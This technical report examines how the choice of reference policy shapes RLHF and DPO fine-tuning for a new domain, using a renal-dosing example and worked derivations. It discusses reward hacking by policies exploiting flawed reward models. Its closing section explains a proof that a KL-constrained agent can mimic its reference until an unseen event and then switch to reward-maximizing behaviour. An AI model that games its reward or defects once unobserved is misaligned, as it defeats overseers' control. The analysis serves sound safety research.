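# Choosing the reference policy when fine-tuning for an unfamiliar domain

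## What a reference policy does, and what makes a domain unfamiliar

Developers pretrain a chat model on a large body of text, teach it to answer questions, and then adjust it using people's judgements of which answers are better. In that last stage, most methods penalize the model for drifting away from a second, frozen model called the reference policy, which is usually a copy of the model from just before the stage began. Cha and Cho (2025) point out in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* that most research takes this copy as given and studies only how to keep the model close to it. The choice of reference matters more when training moves to a subject that the model handles badly.

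Suppose a hospital group wants a general chat model to answer pharmacists' questions about drug doses in kidney failure. It has a few thousand pages of guidance, several hundred answers written by senior pharmacists, and ten thousand pairs of answers in which a pharmacist marked the better one. The trainers could train the model on these comparisons while keeping it close to the general chat model. They could instead train a copy on the guidance and written answers first, then use that copy as the reference. They could also use somebody else's stronger model as the reference, or have no reference at all. The general model writes clearly and declines dangerous requests, but it is poor at dosing for kidney failure. A penalty for departing from it protects that weakness along with the strengths the trainers want to keep.

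### The objective

A policy is a model viewed as a rule for choosing outputs. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible answer y. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a policy to imitate example answers. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. A reward model is a network that learns from such pairs to score any answer.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how these parts fit together in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Trainers start with SFT, sample pairs of answers from the resulting model, ask people to compare them, and fit a reward model to the comparisons. The usual fitting rule, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices: if one answer scores 1 point higher than another, people should pick it about 73% of the time, and at 2 points about 88%. Reinforcement learning,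 typically with an algorithm called PPO, then looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a weight β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from those of the reference, π_ref. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as setting the penalty for moving away from the reference distribution, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to it.

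The trainer samples an answer from the policy, computes its log-probability under both the policy and the reference, and subtracts β times the difference from the score. In this step the reference only assigns probabilities to the policy's text and generates none of its own. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that this can still take a lot of compute at scale, because it requires a full pass over every sampled answer.

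### Two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, and its direction determines what the penalty discourages. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the usual textbook dose and a specialist's correction for kidney failure, and the policy gives each a 50% probability after training. The table shows the divergence in both directions for three possible references, using natural logarithms.

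| Reference's probability for the correction | KL(π ‖ π_ref), "reverse" | KL(π_ref ‖ π), "forward" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.01% | 3.91 | 0.69 |

As the reference's probability for the correction shrinks, the reverse divergence keeps growing, while the forward divergence levels off at about 0.69. If instead the reference splits evenly and the policy gives the correction only 1%, the two figures swap, to 0.64 for reverse and 1.61 for forward. So reverse KL penalizes the policy heavily for adding something the reference lacks and rather lightly for dropping something the reference has, while forward KL does the opposite.

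The objective above uses reverse KL, as nearly everyone does. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as the most common penalty, and Cha and Cho add that trainers rarely use forward KL at scale because it is unstable. Reverse KL is the less convenient direction for the hospital, which is fine-tuning to add what the general model lacks. With β at 0.1, raising the correction's probability from 1% to 50% incurs a penalty of 0.16 points of reward. The change is worthwhile only if the correction outscores the textbook answer by about 0.33 points. If the reference starts at 0.01%, the required gap rises to about 0.78, which is hardly prohibitive if the reward model clearly favours the correction.

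### What the penalty is for

The penalty does several jobs, and the same model need not be the best choice for all of them.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) asked people to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Loosening the penalty too far can make a model's output degenerate, as happened to one 7-billion-parameter chat model when Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) lowered β from 0.01 to 0.005 in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. The penalty also preserves variety. Without it, the best policy under the objective gives the single top-scoring answer every time, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls "preference collapse".

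It also limits the exploitation of a faulty reward. A reward model is trained on a certain range of answers, and Rafailov and colleagues say one reason for the constraint is to keep the policy within the range where the scores are accurate. Outside that range, a policy can score highly with long, confident but unhelpful answers, or by repeating rare words that the reward model overrates. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues that shows this effect. They split a set of preferences in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

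*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) offers a short argument that the penalty also protects abilities the model already has. The reference policy has zero penalty, so the best policy must gain at least enough reward to offset its own. Its divergence from the reference is therefore at most Δr/β, where Δr is the gain in average reward. If a model's stored knowledge shows only in its answers and changes smoothly as they change, that knowledge cannot move far either. The guarantee is loose at ordinary settings, however. At β = 0.1, Pinsker's inequality, which converts the divergence into a maximum shift in probability, gives no protection once the reward gain passes 0.2 points. The argument does show that the penalty protects the knowledge of whichever model serves as the reference. *Style-Debiased DPO* uses a model that has already absorbed new facts through further pretraining, so the penalty protects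 those facts along with the old ones. If the original model had been the reference, the penalty would have kept the policy close to a model without the new facts.

The reference's remaining job, helping to define the reward, exists only in direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced to replace the separate reward model and reinforcement learning with a single loss on preference pairs. An answer's learned reward, up to a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt, is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the answer to the reference's. Suppose the policy assigns each answer in a pair a probability of 2%. If the reference assigned 1% to the better answer and 4% to the worse one, the learned reward favours the better answer, and DPO treats the pair as largely learned. If the reference's two numbers were swapped, the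 learned reward would favour the worse answer, even though the policy is the same. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* adds that this reward is unreliable where the reference's probability is very small and undefined where it is zero.

In the hospital's case, these jobs favor different models. Almost any competent model will keep sentences coherent. Limiting reward exploitation requires a reference that tends to produce answers like those the pharmacists compared. Refusals and general knowledge are in the general chat model, while any knowledge of renal dosing is in the adapted copy.

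### The reference and the starting point are separate choices

The initial policy is the model whose weights training starts from. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as both the initial policy and the reference, and the two coincide so often that they are easy to confuse. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training library, lists the reference as a separate, optional setting. The library uses the model the user supplies or, if the setting is left empty, the model as it stood before DPO began.

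The hospital's trainers could therefore start from the adapted copy and keep the general chat model as the reference. The penalty would then be above zero at the first step and would push against the adaptation they had just made. Or they could start from the general model and use the adapted copy as the reference, so that the penalty pulls the policy towards the new domain.

PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its previous version. This limit is easy to confuse with the one on distance from the reference, but many small updates can still take the policy far from the reference.

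### Three faults behind the word "unfamiliar"

A domain can be unfamiliar to a model in at least three ways, and they call for different repairs.

Good answers may be rare under the model, which this report calls poor coverage. Besides the drawback shown in the table above, poor coverage makes good answers hard to sample. An answer with a probability of 0.01% turns up about once in 10,000 draws, so a method that learns from the policy's own samples may never sample it and so never reward it. Cha and Cho call this the "sampling trap". They argue that it particularly affects small models, because developers often make those by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one, and distillation tends to remove rare behaviour.

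The model may instead rank answers wrongly. A reference that gives 30% probability to the right dose and 40% to a dangerous one has ample coverage but the wrong order, while one that gives them 0.02% and 0.01% has the right order but almost no coverage. Wrong ranking is common even on general chat data. Liu and colleagues tested two SFT models on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions with answers scored by GPT-4. Both models gave the better answer the higher probability in only about 44% of pairs, which is worse than chance. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, compared three versions of Llama-3-8B on the training part of the same data: pretrained only, after SFT, and after a further round of preference training. The stronger versions made fewer mistakes, but even the strongest favoured the worse answer in about 45%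 of pairs. Some of these mistakes may reflect length more than quality, since every extra word lowers an answer's total probability. But DPO uses that total, so misranked pairs affect training whatever their cause.

Or the model may misjudge its own uncertainty, which is a failure of calibration. A model that puts 95% on its dosing answers and is right 60% of the time has this fault, even if it ranks most pairs correctly. An overconfident reference leaves little probability for alternatives, so training heavily penalizes moving toward them. Trainers can't detect the problem from preference pairs alone. They need questions with known answers so that they can compare the model's confidence with how often it is right.

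Fixing one fault can leave another in place. SFT on the pharmacists' answers improves coverage by making such answers more probable. But it may not improve how the model ranks two answers that both look like a pharmacist's work, and it may leave the model overconfident.

### The candidates, and what trainers usually do

The options for a reference come down to six:

- The base model, here the general chat model before any work on the new domain, preserves general abilities and carries whichever of the three faults the domain exposes.
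- A domain-adapted model is the base model after further pretraining or SFT on specialist material.
- A stronger outside model may know the domain better, but its probabilities can differ from the trained model's in ways that have nothing to do with the domain.
- Several models combined, for instance by averaging, might join one model's general behaviour to another's expertise.
- An updated reference starts as one of the above, and the trainers replace it with a more recent copy of the policy as training goes on.
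- Training with no reference removes the anchor altogether, and usually puts some other form of regularization in its place.

The usual practice is to adapt the model to the domain first, then use the adapted model as the reference. OpenAI's current guide, *Direct preference optimization*, recommends SFT on a subset of the preferred answers, followed by DPO starting from the SFT model. It describes β as controlling how strictly the new model adheres to "its previous behavior", which here means the SFT model's behaviour. An earlier OpenAI guide, *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), explains that after SFT the model already leans towards correct responses, so DPO has less to change and runs more stably. This advice will remain useful after the service it was written for is gone. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to newcomers in May 2026, and remaining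 customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

The 2025 guide also lists "learning completely new tasks" among the things DPO is not good for, and adding entirely new knowledge among the things SFT is not good for. SFT and then DPO is a sensible plan for the hospital if the general model only phrases its dosing advice badly. If the model lacks the pharmacology, the usual sequence may produce a reference that sounds like a pharmacist but still gets the doses wrong.

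The convention also assumes that the SFT model generated the answers people compared, which is why Rafailov and colleagues chose it as the reference. Specialist datasets often break this assumption because their pairs are written by experts or sampled from some other model. When the model behind the data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest training a model to imitate the preferred answers in the dataset and using that as the reference. This is SFT on the new domain, but they recommended it to bring the reference closer to the source of the data rather than to teach the model the subject.

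## Derivations: how a reference that lacks or misranks good answers limits training

The objective of reward minus a KL penalty has an exact solution, so we can calculate how much a weak reference would limit the policy if training worked perfectly. The limit depends heavily on β, the weight on the penalty. At the small values trainers often use, the optimal policy can be right nearly always even if the reference almost never is. Reaching that policy is harder, because training has to find the good answers first, and in DPO the gradient towards them can shrink before the policy has learned to produce them.

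### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the trainer wants the policy π with the highest value of

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over every possible answer y. Rafailov and colleagues set out the solution in an appendix. Dividing by −β turns the problem into one of minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. The reward can then move inside the logarithm, which gives log( π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)) ). The quantity under π in that fraction does not sum to 1 over all answers, so it isn't yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own total, called Z, makes it one. The expression to minimize is now the KL divergence between π and this new distribution, minus log Z.

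Z depends on the reference and the reward but not on the policy, so training cannot change it. KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

The best policy is the reference with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled to sum to 1. An answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward. The formula depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β, so the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. A β of 0.7 with rewards of up to 10 lets the policy move further from the reference than a β of 0.1 with rewards of up to 1.

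### A worked example with three answers

Suppose a pharmacist asks the hospital's model what dose to give a patient with kidney failure, and the model can reply with the correct dose, a plausible but wrong dose, or incoherent text. Each reply can stand for a class of differently worded answers, because the formula applies to the class's total probability as long as every answer in it earns the same reward.

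| Reference | Correct | Plausible but wrong | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.100 |
| Domain-adapted model | 0.100 | 0.890 | 0.010 |

If the correct answer has a reward of 1 and the other two have 0, the formula at β = 0.1 multiplies the correct answer's probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Under the base reference, this raises its weight from 0.001 to about 22 before normalization, against a combined 0.999 for the other two, so its final probability is about 96%. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is only 7.4.

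| Probability of the correct answer | Base reference | Adapted reference |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 10% |
| Best policy at β = 0.1 | 96% | 99.96% |
| Best policy at β = 0.5 | 0.7% | 45% |

Both settings of β are realistic, since Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default in their DPO experiments and 0.5 for summarizing forum posts. The choice of reference hardly affects the end result at 0.1 but greatly affects it at 0.5. The correct answer gets more than half the probability when β is below about 0.14 with the base reference, or below about 0.46 with the adapted one.

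Keeping the base model as the reference and choosing a small β doesn't solve this problem, because a small β also lets errors in the reward affect the policy more. Suppose the reward model overrates strings of rare drug names and gives the incoherent answer 1.2. At β = 0.1, the best policy under the base reference is incoherent 99.9% of the time. Under the adapted reference, it is incoherent 42% of the time, and most of the other replies are correct. Raising β to 0.5 reduces incoherent replies to 6% under the adapted reference, with 42% of replies correct. Under the base reference, 55% of replies are still incoherent at that setting and fewer than 0.5% are correct. No single β fixes the base reference here, because any β small enough to make the correct answer likely also makes the incoherent one likely.

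Much of this protection comes from the adapted reference producing less incoherent text, as well as more correct answers. If adaptation had raised the correct answer to 10% but left incoherent text at 10%, the faulty reward would still push incoherent text to 88% at β = 0.1. Trainers who adapt a model on a small or messy set of specialist documents should check whether incoherent text is still common afterward.

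### Reaching the optimum, and overconfident references

The formula describes where training would end with unlimited samples. In practice samples are limited, and at the start of training the correct answer turns up about once in 1,000 draws from the base model or once in 10 from the adapted one. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) uses the common method of sampling eight answers to each problem and comparing each answer's reward with the average of the other seven. If all eight are wrong, every reward is the same and the group provides no training signal about correctness. Eight draws include a correct answer about 0.8% of the time for the base model and 57% of the time for the adapted one.

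Mittal and colleagues also tested references that approximate an overconfident model fairly well. They raised the base model's probabilities to a power α and rescaled them. Any α above 1 concentrates probability on the answers that were already most likely, without changing how the answers are ranked. In the example above, α = 2 cuts the base reference's probability for the correct answer from one in 1,000 to about one in 820,000. The best policy at β = 0.1 then gives the correct answer a probability of 2.6% instead of 96%. If the adapted reference is sharpened in the same way, that probability is still 99.6%. Miscalibration alone can therefore make a usable reference very restrictive.

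Mittal and colleagues trained models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found that a smaller β gave better and steadier results when the reference was sharpened. A little sharpening (α = 1.25) sometimes helped slightly on hard competition problems. Sharpening favours short answers, and much of the instability went away when they trained on answers of fixed length, though a smaller β still did better. Their reward came from comparing final answers with known solutions, which is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so they could loosen the penalty without the danger in the incoherent-text example. A hospital relying on pharmacists' preferences couldn't assume that loosening the penalty would be as safe.

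### From the optimum to the DPO loss

DPO runs the optimal-policy formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the log-ratio reward described earlier, with its constant now spelled out:

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people pick one answer over another is σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels β log Z. This is what makes the method practical, since computing Z would mean adding up over every answer the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy being trained in place of π* and fit it to the recorded choices. For each preference pair,

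loss = −log σ( β · (Δ − Δ_ref) )

The policy margin Δ is the policy's log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The reference margin Δ_ref is the same difference under the reference. The proof that DPO can represent any pattern of rewards assumes that the reference gives every answer a probability above zero.

Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with a weight of σ(−β(Δ − Δ_ref)), which lies between 0 and 1. If the reference is also the initial policy, the policy margin Δ and the reference margin Δ_ref start out equal, so every pair begins with a weight of one half. The weight falls as the policy margin rises above the reference margin. Rafailov and colleagues have evidence that some weighting of this kind is necessary. When they trained a summarization model with the same kind of update but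 no weight, it ended up repeating the word "when" for line after line.

### Misranked pairs

A misranked pair has a negative reference margin, meaning the reference assigns the worse answer a higher probability. On such a pair, the gradient weight shrinks too soon. Yuan and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction" and illustrate it with β = 1, a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1. The reference makes the worse answer about 20 times as probable as the better one. Training has cut that ratio to 2.7, so the policy still misranks the pair, but the gradient weight has already fallen to 0.119, less than a quarter of its starting value. It will be 0.047 by the time the policy makes the two answers equally probable.

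At β = 0.1 the same margins would give a weight of 0.45, so a small ranking error does little harm at the usual settings. But an answer's log-probability is a sum over its words, so the log-probabilities of two long answers can easily differ by 30. With a reference margin of −30 and a policy margin of −10, the weight at β = 0.1 is again 0.119.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the policy ranks a pair correctly only when the pair's loss is at or below −log σ(−βΔ_ref). For a reference margin Δ_ref of −3 and β = 1, that threshold is 0.049. The loss starts at 0.693, so it can fall by more than 90% while the policy still prefers the wrong answer.

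Would the ranking come right if training ran all the way to the optimum? Chen and colleagues answer this with a second result. If a share a of people prefer the better answer, the best policy satisfies

π*(better) / π*(worse) = [ π_ref(better) / π_ref(worse) ] · ( a / (1 − a) )^(1/β)

Suppose three people in four prefer the better answer, but the same reference favours the worse one by about 20 to 1. At β = 0.1 the second factor is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the best policy favours the better answer by nearly 3,000 to 1. At β = 1 the factor is only 3, and the best policy still favours the worse answer by almost 7 to 1. More training would not help in the second case; the trainers would need a lower β, a better reference or more decisive preferences.

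Their measurements suggest that real DPO training mostly stops short of an optimum that would have ranked pairs well. They calculated that perfect optimization of Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open chat model, would rank between 90% and 100% of a set of validation pairs correctly, depending on β, but the actual model ranked only 42% correctly. That gap somewhat overstates the failure, because the pairs came from a different dataset and the model may never have trained on anything like them. In a cleaner test, Chen and colleagues ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B and checked the ranking of the training pairs themselves, which came from conversations in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful reply. In the Pythia run that they describe most fully, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs were ranked correctly by the time validation loss was lowest. Ranking improved substantially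 only long after the model had begun to overfit. Most of the pairs that ended up correct were ones the reference had already ranked correctly.

SFT does little to correct the ranking. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on the preferred answers alone, ranking accuracy barely rose. They point out that such training never shows the model which of two answers is worse.

Better ranking also doesn't guarantee better answers. During DPO on Pythia, ranking accuracy and the quality of the model's own answers, as judged by GPT-4, rose together at first. Once the weights had moved far enough from the reference, ranking kept improving while quality fell. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied how strongly the reference counted in the loss. They guess that pushing too hard on the pairs damages writing ability acquired in pretraining. A remedy for misranked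 pairs therefore has to push harder on those pairs while still keeping the model close to the reference elsewhere.

### Ignoring the reference only where it is wrong

Choosing a better reference leaves much of the problem unsolved, since even the preference-trained Llama-3-8B misranked about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. Yuan and colleagues propose a one-line change to the loss, called Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, that replaces Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref). Training is the same as in DPO when the reference ranks a pair correctly, but when it ranks the pair wrongly, the loss is computed as if the reference gave both answers equal probability. In the example with margins of −3 and −1, this raises the gradient weight from 0.119 to 0.731.

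In their fairest comparison, DPO and HyPO both start from the same SFT version of Llama-3-8B, which is also the reference for both, and all other settings are equal. "Agreement" in the table is the share of held-out pairs in which the trained policy gives the better answer the higher probability. The win rate is the share of replies that a GPT-4 judge preferred to GPT-4's own, adjusted for length.

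| Method | Agreement | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| DPO plus SFT on the preferred answers | 56.3% | 26.1% |
| HyPO | 60.4% | 28.8% |

This is a real improvement for a change that takes almost no extra compute, though the HyPO model still ranks the worse answer higher in about 40% of pairs. Premature satisfaction may explain only part of the gain. The comparison used β = 0.01, at which the weight drops to 0.119 only when the policy margin is 200 above the reference margin. Clipping also puts more weight on misranked pairs from the first step, raising the initial weight from 0.50 to 0.62 for a reference margin of −50.

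Yuan and colleagues report a larger figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across four models and two benchmarks. That version of HyPO also uses a stronger reference, already trained on preferences, and adds a fixed amount to the margin that every pair must reach. On the SFT version of Llama-3-8B, the full recipe has a win rate of 34.7%, which falls to 29.3% with the ordinary SFT reference, so the better reference contributed about as much as the clipping. The full recipe maintained its performance on most tests of general ability, but the same model scored 49.7% on school-level maths problems, compared with 54.7% for DPO.

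HyPO assumes that the label is right whenever it disagrees with the reference. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could amplify labelling errors that a sound reference would have counteracted. The assumption is easier to defend in an unfamiliar domain, because a general model's judgement on renal dosing should carry little weight against a pharmacist's. It is weaker for pairs that differ mainly in tone or clarity, where the general model may well be more reliable than a hurried annotator. UltraFeedback consists of general instructions, so these results don't show how well the method would work on specialist data.

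### Does poor coverage trap training?

Besides the sampling trap, Cha and Cho describe a "learning trap", in which a reference that lacks good answers blocks a rare good one even after training has found it. They argue this separately for reinforcement learning and for DPO.

In reinforcement learning, the penalty on an answer grows without limit as its probability under the reference approaches zero, so it eventually cancels any reward. But the growth is slow. Each tenfold drop in the reference's probability adds 2.3β to the penalty for making the answer common, which is 0.23 points of reward at β = 0.1. In the worked example, raising the correct answer's probability from 0.1% to 96% incurs a penalty of 0.69 points on each such answer, which is less than the reward of 1. With the same reward and β, the best policy gives the correct answer a probability of one half if its reference probability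 is about 1 in 22,000, and only about two in a million if it is one in ten billion. The penalty therefore keeps an answer rare only if its reference probability is low enough relative to the reward and β.

The DPO half of Cha and Cho's argument has a flaw. They say that the gradient is close to zero from the outset if the reference gives the preferred answer a tiny probability and the rejected one a moderate probability. But their calculation assumes a policy that already ranks the two answers about equally. A policy that starts as a copy of the reference has the same margin between the answers as the reference, so the two margins cancel and the gradient weight is one half. The signal fades later, as the policy closes the gap between the answers, which is the premature fading that Yuan and colleagues describe.

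The claim does hold when the initial policy and the reference are different models. The table gives the gradient weight for the correct answer paired with the plausible wrong one from the worked example. Each cell lists the weight at the first step, then the weight once the policy ranks the two answers equally.

| Initial policy | Reference | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.50, then 0.34 | 0.50, then 0.03 |
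| Adapted | Adapted | 0.50, then 0.45 | 0.50, then 0.25 |
| Adapted | Base | 0.39, then 0.34 | 0.09, then 0.03 |
| Base | Adapted | 0.61, then 0.45 | 0.91, then 0.25 |

At β = 0.1, all of these combinations still give the pair a useful training signal. At β = 0.5, training an adapted model against the base reference comes close to what Cha and Cho describe, with a weight of 0.09 at the first step. The loss counts the progress made during adaptation as if preference training had achieved it, so the updates are small. Starting from the base model with the adapted one as reference has the opposite effect, and the weight is largest at the beginning.

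Cha and Cho compare two pipelines that produce compact models of the same size. One distils a larger model into a smaller one and then trains the smaller one on preferences. The other trains the larger model on preferences first and distils it afterwards. Their simplest setting replaces text with points on a plane. The true distribution has eight clusters, the larger model has six components to cover them, and the distilled model has four or three. The reward is highest at the centre of one chosen cluster. Over 20 random seeds, with PPO, DPO and GRPO, a related reinforcement-learning method, preference training before distillation earned more reward and put more probability on the chosen cluster in nearly every setting. The models started fairly close in average reward, though the larger one produced more than twice as many top-scoring samples as the three-component model. Preference training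 widened the gap, and longer training did not enable the pipeline that distilled first to catch up.

They repeated the comparison with SmolLM2, a family of small language models. One pipeline used a 360-million-parameter model as the reference, and the other used a 135-million-parameter model distilled from it. Training the larger model first again gave higher reward and steadier results across three seeds, with both PPO and DPO. But under DPO, the pipeline that distilled first kept slightly broader coverage of the original distribution.

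These results are decent evidence for doing preference training before compression, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the reference alone. The two references differ in size as well as coverage, and each is also the initial policy in its pipeline, so a better starting point or greater capacity could account for the advantage. No run keeps the initial policy fixed and changes only the reference. The target in the SmolLM2 test also doesn't match the theory very well. Cha and Cho built the reward from a third model, distilled from the 360-million-parameter one to concentrate on its most probable text. Training therefore rewarded sentences that the larger reference already favoured, whereas the learning trap concerns good behaviour that a reference has almost lost. Cha and Cho list among the limitations that every response in that test began from the single prompt "The" and that the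 preferences contained no errors.

### Answers that appear in no preference pair

The reference can hinder good answers, as shown above, but it is also supposed to hinder bad ones. DPO and reinforcement learning differ in this second respect. The formula at the start of this section gives the same optimum for both, but DPO reaches it only if the preference data determine the whole policy, which a finite set of pairs rarely does.

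Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, show the gap with an example of three answers. The reference gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero. The data contain one pair, in which people prefer the first answer to the second. Because the reference gives those two answers equal probability, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for them, and it reaches its minimum whenever the second answer has probability zero. A policy that gives the first answer 10%, the second nothing and the third 90% therefore minimizes the loss. Exact optimization of reward minus the KL penalty cannot produce that policy, because it multiplies each answer's reference probability by some factor, and the third answer's reference probability is zero. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that the policies the KL-penalized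 method can reach are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss.

A probability of exactly zero breaks an assumption in DPO's own proof, but the two methods still differ when the probability is small and positive. If the zero is replaced with 0.002 and the rest is split evenly, the 10–0–90 policy still minimizes the DPO loss. The KL-penalized method can now favour the third answer by the same 9 to 1, but at β = 0.1 it does so only if the reward model scores that answer about 0.77 points above the first. The penalty therefore doesn't rule out a bad answer, but the reward model has to make a sizeable error before that answer can dominate.

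DPO won't necessarily shift probability to the third answer, because training starts near the reference and moves in small steps, and many minimizers of the loss are harmless. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight possible answers, using preference data that left out many combinations. DPO raised the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen answers, but PPO kept their probabilities low because it samples answers from the policy and applies the penalty to them.

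DPO did worse in a much larger test, in which Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter coding model on competition problems, using correct and incorrect programs from the dataset as preference pairs. After one epoch, the DPO model solved none of the test problems and often wrote meaningless code. The SFT model had solved 15.2%, and PPO raised that to 22.4%. The result fits the counterexample, but PPO was also trained on the results of running its own programs against test cases, while DPO used only the fixed pairs. On a separate set of safety preferences, DPO did better when the reference had first been trained on safe answers from the same data.

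In DPO, the reference affects the loss only through its margins on the pairs in the dataset. If all ten thousand of the hospital's pairs concern dosing, none of them covers the general model's tendency to decline dangerous requests, so using that model as the reference adds no term to the loss that would preserve this tendency.

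## Derivations: whether a reference still restrains the policy in new situations

Outside the preference data, the KL penalty gives reinforcement learning an advantage over DPO only if staying close to the reference is useful there. The hospital trusts its senior pharmacists, and a model fine-tuned to imitate their answers is the nearest substitute that can assign probabilities to text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved that in new situations a policy may stay close to such an imitation without staying close to the people it imitates, even if the imitation is as good as its data allow.

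### Two small divergences do not bound a third

The trainers want a small KL(π ‖ people), so that the policy rarely does anything the pharmacists wouldn't. The penalty limits KL(π ‖ π_ref), and imitation training reduces KL(people ‖ π_ref) by penalizing the imitator for giving low probability to things the pharmacists did. But KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that two points close to a third must be fairly close to each other. Small values of these two divergences therefore don't guarantee a small KL(π ‖ people).

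Cohen and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose the people never produce heads, while the imitator produces heads 1% of the time. KL(people ‖ π_ref) is only 0.01. A policy that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes produces heads and they never do. In the hospital, heads might be a full dose of a drug that failing kidneys cannot clear. No pharmacist would recommend that dose, but training on several hundred example answers won't reduce the imitator's probability of recommending it to zero.

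A policy that copied the imitator would make this mistake only once in 100 answers. Reward training is more dangerous because it can amplify the error. If the reward model favours the full dose, a policy that always recommends it is only 4.6 nats from the reference (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). At β = 0.1, the penalty is less than half a point of reward.

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, prove that a student model can be close to its teacher in the more useful direction, with a small KL(student ‖ teacher), under conditions that limit how far any candidate student strays from the teacher. This result is hard to apply to imitating people, because the teacher has to disclose probabilities as well as answers. A larger language model can do that, but a pharmacist can't state the probability of every answer they might have written.

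### Why simple behaviour stays cheap in new situations

With enough tosses, an imitator would learn that heads never comes up. Theorem 1 in Cohen and colleagues' paper instead deals with situations that have never occurred, so the imitator has had no chance to learn from them.

The imitator in the theorem is an idealization called Solomonoff induction. It gives every computer program that could be producing the people's behaviour a starting weight of 2^(−length in bits), so shorter programs count for more. It then reweights the programs by how well they predicted the actions seen so far, and predicts the next action with the weighted average of their predictions. A separate agent maximizes a utility function, such as total reward, within a KL budget for its whole lifetime.

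Let E be an event that has not happened yet, such as the first question about a newly licensed drug. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program in the imitator's collection and write a modified copy. The copy behaves identically until E happens, then finds and follows a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
2. The modification adds Δ bits of code, which describe E, the utility function, a target for the reward and a general search procedure. The copy's starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
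3. Until E happens, the program and its copy make identical predictions, so no data can favour one over the other. The ratio of their weights is unchanged when E arrives.
4. The same is true of every program, so the modified copies together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator must give any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy gives it.
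5. The policy's divergence from the imitator is therefore at most Δ × ln 2, or about 0.69Δ nats, for the rest of the agent's life. (The published theorem divides by log 2 where this step multiplies, which makes its bound looser but still true.)

If Δ were 30 bits, the switch would use at most 21 nats, a penalty of about 2.1 points at β = 0.1. The agent would incur that penalty once and could then collect reward indefinitely. Δ does not depend on how careful the people were, so the bound would be the same even if they had never behaved like the reward-maximizing policy.

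The amount of training data doesn't appear in Δ either. More demonstrations eliminate programs that predict badly, but until E happens, a program and its modified copy are either both eliminated or both kept. More data can help only by covering the simple events, so that the events still unseen take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues ask readers to compare the simplest unprecedented event of their past month with the simplest one from their second month of life.

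Their Proposition 2 shows how slowly this protection builds up. As time passes, the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that rises without limit. The proof counts reaching a given time step as a new event, and some very large numbers have very short descriptions. A simple new event also comes much sooner than those distant time steps. By the time an agent's age has doubled, it will have passed a power of two, and specifying which one takes roughly 4 bits after a million steps and 5 after a trillion, plus a constant. The agent can imitate the reference until then and keep its whole KL budget for later.

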